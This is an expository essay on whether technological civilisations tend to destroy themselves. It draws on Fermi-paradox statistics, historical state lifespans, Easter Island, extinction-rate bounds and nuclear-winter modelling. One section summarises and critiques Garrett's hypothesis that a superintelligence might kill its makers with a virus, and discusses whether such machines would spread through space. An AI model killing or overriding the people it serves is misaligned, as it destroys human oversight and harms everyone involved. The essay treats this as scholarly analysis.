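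They argue for a high f on the grounds that life appeared early on Earth and that evolution tends to produce greater complexity. But Hanson notes that many biologists regard advanced tool use, which evolved only once, as a very unlikely accident. An observation selection effect also biases the evidence from Earth, because intelligent observers will always find that intelligence evolved on their own planet, even if it evolved nowhere else in the Galaxy.

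The limit is also less firm than it looks, because N is an average. If the Galaxy contained three other civilisations on average, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of there being none at any given moment. An L of 15,000 years would therefore be hard to rule out, even in the optimistic case and even if astronomers were certain to notice every civilisation.

A telescope can detect a civilisation's signals only while they are passing the Earth. If a civilisation 1,000 light years away began transmitting 5,000 years ago and stopped after 200 years, its signals passed the Earth between 4,000 and 3,800 years ago, when nobody had a radio. Rahvar and Rouhani therefore overstate what a telescope can detect. They argue that because light takes about 100,000 years to cross the Galaxy, any civilisation that broadcast during the past 100,000 years should have signals reaching the Earth now.

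They also calculate that two civilisations with ships travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would need about 200,000 years to find each other. Civilisations could therefore last for tens of thousands of years, and even overlap, without meeting.

### Whether the silence is surprising

The absence of visible alien civilisations is a paradox only if there is good reason to expect them. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) argues that there is not, and that the expectation comes from multiplying single guesses as though they were known values.

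Sandberg and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary equation that has nine factors, each of which could be anything from 0 to 0.2. Using the middle value, 0.1, for all nine gives a one in a billion chance that a given star has a civilisation. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it has none is less than one in 10<sup>43</sup>. But when they picked each factor at random, 21 per cent of the simulated galaxies were empty, because a few very low factors can make the whole product tiny. Using only the average value of each factor leaves out this possibility, just as using an average yearly risk leaves out the possibility that a civilisation is in a safe world.

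They then did the same with the Drake equation. For L, they allowed anything from 100 years to 10 billion, with each power of ten equally likely. The origin of life was by far the most uncertain factor, because nobody knows what chemical steps it requires or how often they happen. The average for N was 27 million civilisations, but the median was only 0.32. They put the chance that humanity was alone in the Galaxy at 52 per cent, even before taking account of the silence.

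How much the silence raises that figure depends on what is absent. Finding no signals from 1,000 stars raises it only to 53 per cent. If nobody has ever settled this part of the Galaxy, and people would know if anyone had, it rises to 99.6 per cent.

The change in each factor matters more for the question of self-destruction. In these calculations, the silence cuts the median estimate for how often life begins by at least a factor of seven, and in one case by a factor of about 10<sup>37</sup>. The median for L, the length of time a civilisation remains detectable, starts at a million years and never falls below about 450,000. The silence changes the most uncertain estimate the most, so it mainly suggests that life is rare. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that it gives very little reason to expect humanity's early extinction.

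The absence of visible alien civilisations does not show that civilisations last a long time. "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" assumes a one-in-eight chance that L, the length of time a civilisation stays detectable, is under 1,000 years, and seeing no aliens hardly changes that chance.

The argument also depends on how little people know about the origin of life. Sandberg and colleagues gave that factor a standard deviation of 50 powers of ten, which other scientists might consider excessive. But they report that their conclusion about L would hold unless the uncertainty about the early steps shrank to less than about seven powers of ten. The uncertainty might shrink that far if astronomers found that life had begun independently on many planets, and the silence would then become a more serious warning. Hanson also thinks such a discovery would be bad news.

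### How much astronomers could have missed

Searches for alien signals have also covered only a small fraction of the stars and types of signal they could cover. In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, the radio astronomer Michael Garrett (2024) cites a survey of 1,327 nearby stars at radio frequencies from 1.10 to 3.45 gigahertz. The Galaxy has at least 75 million times as many stars. Even around the surveyed stars, the survey would have missed a civilisation that transmitted at 5 gigahertz, used lasers, or was silent while the telescope was pointing at it. Garrett notes that large radio telescopes see only a very small patch of sky at once, and that existing SETI instruments are far from able to watch the whole sky.

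Distance also limits which civilisations we could detect. Sandberg and colleagues cite estimates that humanity's ordinary radio emissions would be detectable from about 59 light years away, in a Galaxy roughly 100,000 light years across. A powerful message aimed at one target, like the one astronomers sent from the Arecibo telescope in 1974, might be detectable from up to 4,800 light years away. The nearest civilisation could therefore be much like ours and still be far too distant for us to detect.

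Machines that captured most of a galaxy's starlight would give off that energy as heat, which infrared telescopes could detect. A survey of about 100,000 galaxies found none where a civilisation was using more than 85 per cent of the starlight, but it could not rule out a civilisation that used 1 per cent.

A civilisation may also become harder to detect without being harmed. *Galactic-scale macro-engineering* (2014) points out that people at first often took L in the Drake equation to mean a civilisation's actual lifetime, although the Earth is gradually fading as a strong radio source. *The Temporal Aspect of the Drake Equation and SETI* suggests adding a term for the share of a civilisation's lifetime that falls within the "communication window".

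Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, estimates how long that window might be. He assumes that a technology becomes visible across space at a certain level of performance, and is obsolete or unrecognisable to us once it is a million times better. That improvement takes about 20 doublings. If performance doubles every 25 years, a civilisation is detectable for about 500 years. If it doubles every 5 years, which Garrett thinks is reasonable for an age of AI, the window is 100 years, and if it doubles every year, the window is about 20 years.

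The model assumes that better technology is always harder to see. Garrett acknowledges that old equipment might stay in use, that a civilisation might build beacons to last for thousands of years, and that growing energy use would produce more waste heat. His two papers illustrate how little the absence of visible civilisations can show. In 2024 he attributed it to civilisations dying within two centuries, and in 2025 to civilisations being visible for only a few decades, though they may live for an extremely long time.

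*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) describes the possibility that civilisations repeatedly collapse and recover. If each were detectable for a tenth of the time, only a tenth would be detectable at any moment. Most of the Galaxy could then show no signs of technology even if technological civilisations were common. This would support the claim that civilisations tend to collapse, but not that they die out.

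### What a dead civilisation would look like

Astronomers could test the idea of self-destruction more directly by looking for remains. Stevens, Forgan and O'Malley James (2015), in *Observational Signatures of Self-Destructive Civilisations*, worked out what several disasters on an Earth-like planet would look like from another star, and for how long:

| Disaster | What astronomers might see | How long it would last |
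|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | A gamma-ray flash, a green glow in the upper air, damaged ozone, then dust | Up to 5 years |
| Engineered disease | Gases from decaying bodies | 1 to 30 years |
| Tiny machines that turn living matter into copies of themselves | Thick dust and artificial deserts | More than 1,000 years |
| Air pollution | Industrial gases | 10 to 100,000 years |
| Collisions between satellites | A ring of debris round the planet | Up to 100,000 years |
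| Nuclear waste in the star | Unusual elements in the star's light | Possibly more than 100,000 years |
| Destruction of the whole planet | A ring of dust round the star | Up to 100,000 years |

A nuclear war on another planet would be hard to see. Stevens and colleagues calculated that if every nuclear weapon on Earth exploded at once, an observer would have to be closer to Earth than Saturn is to the Sun for the flash to look as bright as a relatively nearby gamma-ray burst. The arsenal would have to be at least a billion times more powerful for the flash to be detectable from outside the Solar System. A war's later effects on the planet's atmosphere might be easier to see, but an asteroid impact could also fill the air with dust. Astronomers would have to observe several signs in quick succession to be confident that there had been a war.

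An engineered disease that killed only a planet's intelligent species would be detectable for about a year. If it spread to all animals, about 100 times as much matter would decay, and the resulting gases might remain detectable for decades.

These durations determine how many ruins there are to find. Suppose that one civilisation in the Galaxy destroys itself every century. If the signs last 5 years, there is only about a 5 per cent chance that at least one planet in the Galaxy shows them at a given moment. If each civilisation leaves pollution that lasts 100,000 years, about 1,000 polluted planets are visible in principle.

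The longer-lasting signs are also more ambiguous. No known natural process produces chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in refrigerators, in the amounts that industry does. Some kinds break down within decades, but others last for thousands of years. A planet with only the long-lasting kinds might have lost its civilisation, or its inhabitants might have banned CFCs, as people on Earth did. An artificial ring could likewise belong to a surviving society that was careless with its satellites.

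Finding such signs would also take very good measurements of small planets' atmospheres. Stevens and colleagues expected the James Webb Space Telescope to make these measurements mainly for planets around dim stars within about 33 light years. The absence of known ruins is therefore weak evidence that there are none.

### Artificial intelligence as the filter

Garrett's 2024 paper proposes that AI is the reason civilisations don't last. He expects every technological civilisation to develop AI before it can build self-sufficient settlements on other planets. While all its people are still in one place, competing groups use AI as a weapon and may start a nuclear war that destroys both them and the machines. Alternatively, a superintelligence may decide that its makers use too much space and energy, and kill them with a virus. Garrett concludes that L is only 100 to 200 years.

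He then multiplies an estimate of 0.1 for the astronomical factors by an optimistic 0.1 for life, intelligence and technology. The number of civilisations in the Galaxy at a time, N, is therefore 0.01 × L, or one to two, which is consistent with our not having found any.

But the silence doesn't support this value of L over much higher ones. Garrett notes that biologists suggest values many powers of ten lower for the second factor. If it were 1,000 times lower, civilisations could last 100,000 to 200,000 years and N would be the same. The short lifetime is based on expectations about AI on Earth, not astronomical observations, so anyone who doubts that superintelligence will destroy humanity has no reason to accept it. In an article for The Conversation, Garrett puts it at less than 100 years, roughly the time from 1960, when people became able to exchange signals between stars, to 2040,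 when he expects superintelligence.

Craig Walton, an Earth scientist, raises a more basic objection in the LessWrong discussion *We take it for granted that evolution supports expansion*, which is that a machine that killed its makers would still exist. Machines are better suited to space than living things because they need no air or food and can survive very long journeys. Garrett accepts that they could spread throughout the Galaxy. If superintelligences had replaced many civilisations, there should be more to see than if those civilisations had survived.

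Garrett's nuclear war avoids this problem because it destroys the machines too. The virus avoids it only if the AI kills everyone before it is self-sufficient in Cotra's sense, and so destroys itself. Such a mistake would explain the silence only if nearly every civilisation's AI made it. Walton finds it contrived to suppose that machines always destroy themselves after killing their makers but before reaching other stars. He thinks it more likely that humanity is the first species in the Galaxy to come this far.

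The objection has become harder to avoid as people have considered faster ways to spread through space. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) describes a paper by the astronomer David Kipping that starts from an estimate that self-copying machines could fill a galaxy within 650,000 years. Kipping asks why such machines have not also arrived from other galaxies, since they could survive the journey.

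One reply is that the machines do not spread into space. The astronomers Martin Rees and Mario Livio suggested in 2024 that artificial beings need not be aggressive or expansionist, because natural selection would not have shaped them. Walton answers that it would be odd for an AI to be aggressive enough to kill its makers but have no interest in expanding afterwards. He also expects natural selection to act on machines that copy themselves, because copies many light years apart could not keep one another identical, and the kinds that spread best would become the most common. This argument applies only once some machines have begun to spread, so it does not explain why they would start. A commenter adds that space might be too hostile even for AI.

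In May 2026 Sergey Popov offered another reason why civilisations might stay at home. According to *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026), he argues that civilisations will leave more and more of their biggest decisions to AI, and that a rational AI would see no point in building a galactic empire if the main motives were prestige and romance.

Ivliev agrees about prestige but thinks that many machines would still want a backup. A disaster in one star system could destroy everything a civilisation had made, while a few probes with copies of its knowledge would use hardly any of its resources. Sending a 10-kilogram probe at 1 per cent of the speed of light would take about 12.5 gigawatt-hours, roughly what a square kilometre of solar panels in space would receive in nine hours. The probe could cross the Galaxy in about 10 million years.

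Whether a machine would want a backup depends on its final goal, as Ivliev acknowledges. But Popov's argument can explain the absence of visible civilisations only if it applies to practically all machines. One old civilisation that wanted backups could have seeded a large region of the Galaxy, even if a thousand others never expanded.

Ivliev expects such machines to expand quietly, using small probes that are inactive most of the time and leave stars and planets largely as they are. This would explain why surveys for waste heat have found nothing. Yet he also concludes that civilisations able to send such probes probably never arose within reach of the Solar System, because nobody has found any probes here. The two claims are hard to reconcile, because the quieter the probes are, the weaker the evidence from not finding them. Ivliev himself says that searches for alien objects in the Solar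 System are underdeveloped. Astronomers would have noticed a superintelligence that took the galaxy apart for energy, but they could have missed a dead probe on an asteroid.

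## The record of past societies and species

Historians and archaeologists know of hundreds of states that no longer exist, and fossils show how long species tend to last. These are real outcomes, but none of them is the end of a worldwide civilisation, and astronomers have not yet found an extinct civilisation beyond Earth.

### How long states last

Luke Kemp, who studies societal collapse at the University of Cambridge, collected the start and end dates of more than 440 states over 5,000 years in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (2024). He defines a state as a set of central institutions that impose rules on the people of a territory and force them to hand over resources. His book *Goliath's Curse* (2025) puts the average lifespan of a state at 326 years. Empires of more than a million square kilometres lasted 155 years on average. China's Later Han dynasty ruled for four years,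 and the Byzantine Empire lasted for more than 1,000.

Researchers test whether states become weaker with age by calculating the hazard rate at each age, because an average lifespan does not show this. If 100 states form, 10 end within 50 years, and 20 of the remaining 90 end in the next 50, the hazard rate has risen from 10 to 22 per cent per half-century. Samuel Arbesman calculated the rate for 42 ancient empires and found no rise with age. In Kemp's summary, an empire was just as likely to end at age 20 as at age 200.

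In 2023 Marten Scheffer of Wageningen University and colleagues reached a different answer by studying 324 states from before 1800. They found that the risk to a state climbs over its first 200 years or so and then levels off, according to Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023). They left out more recent states, partly because many still exist. Resilience reports that a second dataset, with 291 societies, gave similar results. By contrast, a person's risk of dying doubles every six or seven years, which is why so few people live past 100, as Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* explains.

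A mixture of strong and weak states could explain why the risk levels off after 200 years, since the weak ones would end first and the survivors would look safer as they aged. It would not explain why the risk climbs before then. A gap in the data might explain part of the climb. MOROS includes only states whose institutions work without relying on the ruler's charisma, so it may omit kingdoms that fell apart when their founders died. Omitting them would make young states look safer than they were.

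### What ended them, and what happened to the people

The MOROS dataset counts some changes much less dramatic than a collapse as the end of a state, such as Rome's change from republic to empire or a coup that put a new dynasty on the Chinese throne. Kemp reserves "societal collapse" for cases in which government, economy and population all fall apart fairly quickly and do not recover for a long time, and says most states did not end that way. CSER, the Cambridge centre where Kemp has worked, planned to label each ending as a collapse, a transformation, a conquest or a change of dynasty. Without such labels, the dataset cannot show how often societies destroyed themselves.

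Scheffer and colleagues suggest that states may weaken as they damage their environment, grow more complex and become more unequal. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* presents a computer model of large states in Europe, Asia and Africa that roughly compares internal crisis with conquest. In the model, 30 per cent of states end in an internal crisis, which happens when the elite outgrows the opportunities available to it. Growing neighbours annex the rest. The largest empires, which few rivals can invade, all end in internal crisis. If this is right, a world government might remove the danger of competition between states and still break down from within.

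In *The rewards of ruin*, Kemp argues that ordinary people often lived better after their rulers fell. In Mycenaean Greece, kings were about 6 centimetres taller than peasants. After the Mycenaean kingdoms and their neighbours broke up, men grew taller across the eastern Mediterranean. Under the Roman Empire, people in Italy were 8 centimetres shorter than they might have been if the earlier growth in height had continued. Kemp's explanation is that people ate better once nobody taxed their grain, and caught fewer diseases once they left the cities.

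However, taller skeletons do not prove that a collapse was good for people. Men's heights and wages also rose after the Black Death, because so many workers had died that the survivors could demand better pay.

The death tolls are very uncertain too. The city of Rome shrank from about a million people to 30,000, but many probably left when the free grain stopped. Archaeologists find it hard to tell a town whose people died from one whose people moved away. In Syria's recent civil war, about 20 times as many people fled their homes as died. *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies* warns that a break in the archaeological record may reflect a change in how people lived rather than a fall in their numbers.

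### Easter Island

The best-known story of a society destroying itself comes from Easter Island, or Rapa Nui, which Polynesian settlers reached by about 1250. The geographer Jared Diamond popularised it in his 2005 book *Collapse*. In this story, the island had about 15,000 people, who carved giant statues and cut down their forests. Food ran short, war and cannibalism followed, and most of the population died in the 1600s. Europeans who visited in the 1700s estimated that only 1,500 to 3,000 people lived there.

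*Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas* (Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the island's population crashed in the 1600s, using DNA from 15 islanders whose remains are in a Paris museum. If a population crashes, everyone born later descends from the few survivors, so their DNA is unusually similar. These islanders were born around 1800, about seven generations after the supposed crash. Each could have had up to 128 ancestors alive then, so even 15 people's DNA can reveal a lot about a small island's population. The researchers simulated populations that had fallen to a tenth or a half of their size, or not fallen at all, and compared the results with the real DNA. They rejected a severe crash in the 1600s, though a slight decline would be harder to detect.

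Science News' *A new study challenges the idea* describes an analysis of the island's rock gardens that estimated a peak population of only about 3,900. If that estimate is right, the Europeans' figures are not evidence of a huge loss.

The environmental part of the Easter Island story is better supported. In an email quoted in Open Forum's *Goliath’s curse*, a review of Kemp's book, Diamond points out that the island was completely deforested and lost almost all its native tree species. But people may not have done all the damage, since Binghamton University's *Rats played major role in Easter Island’s deforestation, study reveals* reports that rats had a large part in it. Mud from the island's freshwater sources indicates a centuries-long drought that began around 1550, according to Columbia Climate School's *What Really Happened on Easter Island?* (2025). A researcher on the drought study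 told SciTechDaily that the deforestation was real, but that there is no strong evidence that the population collapsed before Europeans arrived.

Outsiders caused the population collapse that historians can document on Easter Island. In the 1860s Peruvian slave raiders kidnapped a third of the islanders, and smallpox then killed so many that only about 110 people remained.

The people of Easter Island did lasting damage to their environment, but the evidence no longer supports the claim that this destroyed their society. That also weakens Bologna and Aquino's forecast of global collapse, because it uses a model that researchers first applied to Easter Island to explain a crash that probably did not happen.

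### Why a connected world is different

Even a reliable list of societies that ruined themselves would be weak evidence about the modern world. Past collapses were regional, so people could move elsewhere, which they couldn't do if every country collapsed at once. Cahokia, a city near the Mississippi River, had 10,000 to 15,000 inhabitants about 1,000 years ago. Within about two centuries, people had abandoned the city and a large area around it, but Kemp notes that much of their culture survived for centuries in other communities.

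People have also come to depend more on large systems. Wheat, rice and maize supply about two-thirds of the world's food energy, and an average European uses more than 50 times as much energy as an ice-age hunter-gatherer did. After Somalia's brutal government fell in 1991, infant deaths dropped by 24 per cent within a decade, and Somalis' lives improved by most measures, even compared with neighbouring countries. Kemp does not expect the same if the Danish state collapsed, because Danes rely on their state much more and get much more from it. He expects any future collapse to be far worse than past ones.

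But the end of so many past states does not show that a worldwide civilisation will end. There are about 205 states today. If they lasted 326 years on average, one would end about every 19 months, and the rest of the world would usually carry on. They would all end together only through a common cause, such as a nuclear war, and past states that ended separately, centuries apart, are weak evidence of how likely that is. Countries can also send each other food and keep copies of the same knowledge in many places.

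The closest precedent may be the Bronze Age states around the eastern Mediterranean, which traded with one another and broke up within about a century of 1200 BC. Trouble in one may well have spread to others, but people survived and built new states.

Kemp nevertheless told *The Guardian* that "self-termination is most likely", a remark Tangermann quotes in *Rude Awakening*. That is a judgement about modern weapons, technology and politics as well as history, and it does not follow from the lifespans in MOROS.

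*Extinction of the human species* points out that, to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, in all the environments where people live, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. No societal collapse in recorded history has come close to this.

### A limit on natural extinction

The age of the human species is better evidence about the risk of extinction, at least from natural causes such as asteroids and volcanoes. If the yearly risk were a constant 1 in 14,000, a species would have only about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting 200,000 years, but *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least that long. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) therefore conclude that the natural risk is almost certainly lower. They also report a less cautious limit, the yearly risk that would give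 a species a one-in-ten chance of lasting this long.

The first three rows of this table use their figures for different starting points. The last applies the same calculation to the 81 years since the first nuclear weapons:

| Record of survival | Yearly risk is probably below | Yearly risk is almost certainly below |
|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| *Homo sapiens*, if older fossils count, 315,000 years | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
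| The genus *Homo*, 2 million years | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |
| Since 1945, 81 years | 1 in 35 | 1 in 6 |

Other evidence is consistent with the limits on natural risk. Even the highest extinction rate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite for mammals implies that a typical species lasts more than 500,000 years, and *Homo erectus* lasted over 1.7 million. By one estimate, very large volcanic eruptions happen about every 17,000 years, so people have probably lived through around a dozen.

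Humanity's survival since 1945 puts only a weak limit on the risk from dangers that began that year. Even with a 1 per cent risk of extinction each year, humanity would have had a 44 per cent chance of lasting until now. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think these dangers are probably greater than natural ones. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. If one such war in 1,000 caused extinction, Kennedy's lower figure would mean a 1 in 3,000 risk of extinction that year, more than four times Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' most cautious upper limit on natural risk.

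Modern life can also make a natural danger worse. A new disease that would once have died out in one valley can now spread by plane. The limit therefore applies to natural dangers only if people are no more vulnerable to them than their ancestors were.

### Whether intelligence endangers its owner

Klotz (2026) argues in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* that general intelligence, the ability to solve many different kinds of problem, may be the only survival strategy in nature that threatens the species that has it.

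The argument begins with how long lineages without general intelligence have lasted. Horseshoe crabs have existed for over 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, and cyanobacteria for at least 2.7 billion years. Intelligence also does not seem to have helped animals survive mass extinctions. Being small, eating many kinds of food and sheltering in burrows or water helped animals survive the asteroid that killed off most dinosaurs 66 million years ago. Klotz also cites a study that found larger-brained mammals are at greater risk of extinction because they have longer pregnancies and smaller litters.

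People, by contrast, went from farming to nuclear weapons in about 10,000 years. Klotz thinks this was no accident, because the reasoning that lets a species understand and change its environment also lets it cause damage it can't predict or control. Even an AI with good goals would have this problem, which is a reason to doubt that a more intelligent protector would make the world safe.

The comparison with horseshoe crabs is weak evidence for this. Klotz chose lineages that had survived for a very long time, and acknowledges the resulting survivorship bias. More than 99 per cent of species that have ever lived are extinct, and nearly all of them lacked general intelligence. The surviving lineages show that a group of species can last without general intelligence, but not that lacking it helps them survive.

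The comparison is also between a whole group of related species and a single species. Individual mammal species are a fairer standard, and by that standard *Homo sapiens* is young rather than short-lived. It has existed for 300,000 years so far, whereas the figures for extinct species are complete lifespans.

The mass extinctions do not show whether general intelligence can save a species, because no animal alive at the time could have detected and deflected an asteroid. Klotz accepts that a sufficiently intelligent species might prevent such a disaster, but replies that none has yet done so, and that people have created new dangers faster than ways to control them.

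Species without general intelligence may also endanger themselves. Deer on an island without predators can eat all their food and then starve. Klotz could answer that the deer would destroy only one herd, whereas people have weapons that might threaten their whole species. But humans are the only known species with general intelligence, and they have not died out. Their example shows that intelligence can create such dangers, but it is not enough to estimate how often those dangers are fatal.

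### What survivors cannot see

An observation selection effect might make humanity's record of survival misleading. If a volcano had killed every early human, nobody would be here to study the eruption. In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this effect the "anthropic shadow". It can hide only disasters that leave no observers, so collapses that people survived, such as the fall of Rome, remain in the record.

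Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculated how much this could distort their limit. They assumed that a new species must take some further step, such as developing language or science, before it can study its own past. If that step can happen by chance at any time, the distortion is small. Even if the step is extremely unlikely, the most cautious limit rises by only about a fifth. On a very dangerous planet, the few species that took the step before dying out would have taken it early and would look back on a short history, so humanity's long history is still evidence of safety.

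The distortion could be severe if the step always took nearly 200,000 years. Every species able to study its past would have a long history, even if most species died out within 10,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider it implausible that the step always takes so long, because signs of modern behaviour such as artwork appeared in parts of Africa more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe. Most other great apes also show no sign of a population crash around the time of a huge eruption 74,000 years ago, which suggests that humans did not need extraordinary luck to survive it.

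Some philosophers, including Teruji Thomas in 2024, deny that there is any bias to correct. In a simple example, 100 dangerous planets and 100 safe ones each have one intelligent species. Half of the species on the dangerous planets die out before they develop science, but only one on the safe planets does. That leaves 50 species on dangerous planets and 99 on safe ones. All of them find that their ancestors survived, but about two-thirds live on safe planets. A species that does not know which kind of planet it is on should therefore think it is probably on a safe one, and an ordinary calculation from its record of survival gives the same answer.

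This reply counts survival as evidence, although nobody could have observed their own extinction. The philosopher John Leslie gave an example that makes this seem reasonable. A prisoner faces a firing squad of 50 marksmen, and all of them miss. The prisoner could not have observed being dead, but should still suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose.

### The doomsday argument

The doomsday argument uses people's place in history to predict how soon humanity will end. The physicist Brandon Carter proposed it in 1983, and Leslie developed it.

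Roughly 120 billion people have been born. In one possible future, humanity dies out soon, after 200 billion births. In another, it spreads through space and reaches 200 trillion. A person picked at random from everyone who ever lives would certainly be among the first 200 billion in the short future, but would have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being among them in the long one. If people now alive can think of themselves as picked at random, and the two futures seemed equally likely at first, the short one becomes about 99.9 per cent likely.

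In 1993 the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott estimated how long humanity will last from how long it has already existed. If the present is a random moment in humanity's history, there is a 95 per cent chance that it falls outside the first and last 2.5 per cent. On that assumption, a species 200,000 years old has a 95 per cent chance of lasting between about 5,100 years and 7.8 million years more.

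The doomsday argument depends on who counts as a person. If humanity's distant descendants were different enough to belong in another category, the births of people, as the argument counts them, could stop without anyone dying early. The argument also depends on ignoring that a future with 1,000 times as many people offers 1,000 times as many chances to exist. Some philosophers think people should treat their own existence as evidence for the larger population, which exactly cancels the argument. But Bostrom objects that the same rule would make a philosopher nearly certain, without any astronomical observations, that the universe contains vastly more observers than rival theories predict.

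Even if the argument is sound, it provides no evidence that civilisations destroy themselves. Its conclusion would be the same whether a nuclear war or an asteroid killed everyone, or people gradually stopped having children.

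## Whether nuclear war, pandemics or environmental damage could end humanity

Researchers who study particular hazards start from a war, a disease or a hotter planet and ask how much harm it would do, rather than reasoning from people's place in history. They estimate the chance that the disaster happens and the chance that, if it does, it kills everyone or permanently ends technological society. For example, a disaster with a one-in-two chance of happening this century, and a one-in-1,000 chance of killing everyone if it happens, carries a one-in-2,000 risk of extinction.

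### How close nuclear war has come

The nine nuclear-armed states had about 12,187 warheads in January 2026, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). About 9,745 were in military stockpiles for potential use, and 4,012 of those were deployed with missiles and aircraft. Between 2,100 and 2,200 were on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. The world total has fallen from a peak of over 70,000 in the 1980s, but SIPRI expects it to start rising again. New START, the last treaty limiting the Russian and American arsenals, expired in February 2026.

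People have come close to using nuclear weapons by mistake. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the US Navy dropped practice depth charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, the captain thought war might have begun and ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo, but Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer on board, talked him out of it.

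On 9 November 1979, screens at the American air defence command showed a huge Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live computer system. Officers checked with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected no missiles, and called off the alert within minutes.

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack was unlikely to begin with so few. Sunlight reflected from clouds had set off the warning.

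To estimate a yearly risk from near-misses, we need to know how many there were and how likely each was to end in war. If these three were the only serious ones since 1945, and each had a 10 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war, the average risk would be about 0.4 per cent a year. If each had a 1 per cent chance, it would be about 0.04 per cent. Nobody can measure that chance, because each incident happened only once. Even if Petrov had reported the 1983 alarm as a real attack, his superiors would still have had to decide what to do. The count is uncertain too, since governments may have kept other incidents secret.

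People can learn from near-misses which safeguards failed and which worked, and then repair the faults, but new faults appear. About seven months after exercise data caused a false alarm in 1979, a failed computer chip caused another.

No one has used a nuclear weapon in war for 81 years, but that is too short a time to rule out a 1 per cent annual risk of full-scale nuclear war. *Preliminary Automated Determination of Edibility of Alternative Foods*, a paper on emergency food, cites two models that put the risk at about that level. If it stayed there, the chance of at least one such war in a century would be 63 per cent.

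### Soot and famine

Most deaths in a large nuclear war might happen far from any explosion. Burning cities give off soot, which can stay in the air for years if it rises into the stratosphere, above the rain clouds. The soot spreads around the world and blocks sunlight, so the ground cools and crops fail. Researchers call the most severe form of this cooling a nuclear winter.

*Extinction of the human species* cites estimates by Xia and colleagues, published in 2022, that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. Xia and colleagues fed different amounts of soot into models of the climate, crops and fisheries, then worked out how many people the remaining food could support. Four of their cases were:

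| Soot in the stratosphere | Nuclear weapons used on cities | People killed directly | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million tonnes | 100 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 million tonnes | 250 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 47 million tonnes | 500 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 million tonnes | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In the largest war, the world's harvest of the main crops falls by about 90 per cent in the third and fourth years. The figures in the last column assume that countries stop trading food and that people eat half the grain they now feed to animals. Other responses would greatly change the number of deaths. With 47 million tonnes of soot, for example, there could be enough food for everyone if people ate all the animal feed, wasted nothing and shared the food equally across the world, though that is hard to imagine after a nuclear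 war.

Newer studies look more closely at how farmers could adapt. *Adapting agriculture to climate catastrophes* estimates that the maize harvest would fall by 7 per cent with 5 million tonnes of soot and by 80 per cent with 150 million, and would take 7 to 12 years to recover. Switching to varieties that suit the changing temperatures could raise production by 10 per cent compared with not adapting. *Food System Adaptation and Maintaining Trade Could Mitigate Global Famine* argues that larger changes to food production, along with continued trade, could reduce the famine even in the 150-million-tonne case.

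### How high the smoke would rise

Scientists broadly agree that a large amount of soot in the stratosphere would cool the planet, but they disagree about whether burning cities would put it there. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (Hess, 2020) compares two studies that applied the same climate model to the same imaginary war, in which each country explodes 50 bombs about as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

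In 2014, Mills and colleagues assumed that the fires would put 5 million tonnes of soot between about 9 and 13.5 kilometres up. Soot absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it, which then rises and carries the soot higher. In their simulation, 60 to 70 per cent of the soot reached the stratosphere within a couple of weeks. Average temperatures fell to their lowest in 1,000 years, and frost shortened the growing season by up to 40 days. Populated areas lost 20 to 50 per cent of the ozone that protects them from ultraviolet light.

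Reisner and colleagues, at the nuclear weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, simulated the fires instead of assuming how high the soot would go. In their 2018 paper, *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, the fires produce about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, but nearly all of it stays below about 12 kilometres, where rain can remove it. The effects on global temperature are small and last no more than five years. When they put 5 million tonnes of soot at the greater height, they got much the same cooling as earlier researchers, so the dispute is mainly about the fires.

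A firestorm, in which many fires merge into a single powerful column, needs at least 40 kilograms of fuel per square metre. Robock and colleagues, whose criticisms Hess summarises, point out that the Los Alamos team used data from a suburb of Atlanta. They calculate that the area a bomb would set alight there had only 1.4 kilograms per square metre, less than a tenth as much as any of the Indian and Pakistani urban areas in the earlier studies. The simulated fire also burned in dry air and for only 40 minutes, whereas the Hiroshima fire lasted for hours. In moist air, water vapour condenses in the smoke and gives off heat, which can lift the soot higher, although the resulting rain may wash some of it out.

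The Los Alamos team expected weaker fires because Indian and Pakistani cities are mostly concrete, while Hiroshima's buildings were largely wooden. When a blast knocks down concrete buildings, the rubble can bury flammable material, and fires under it soon run short of oxygen.

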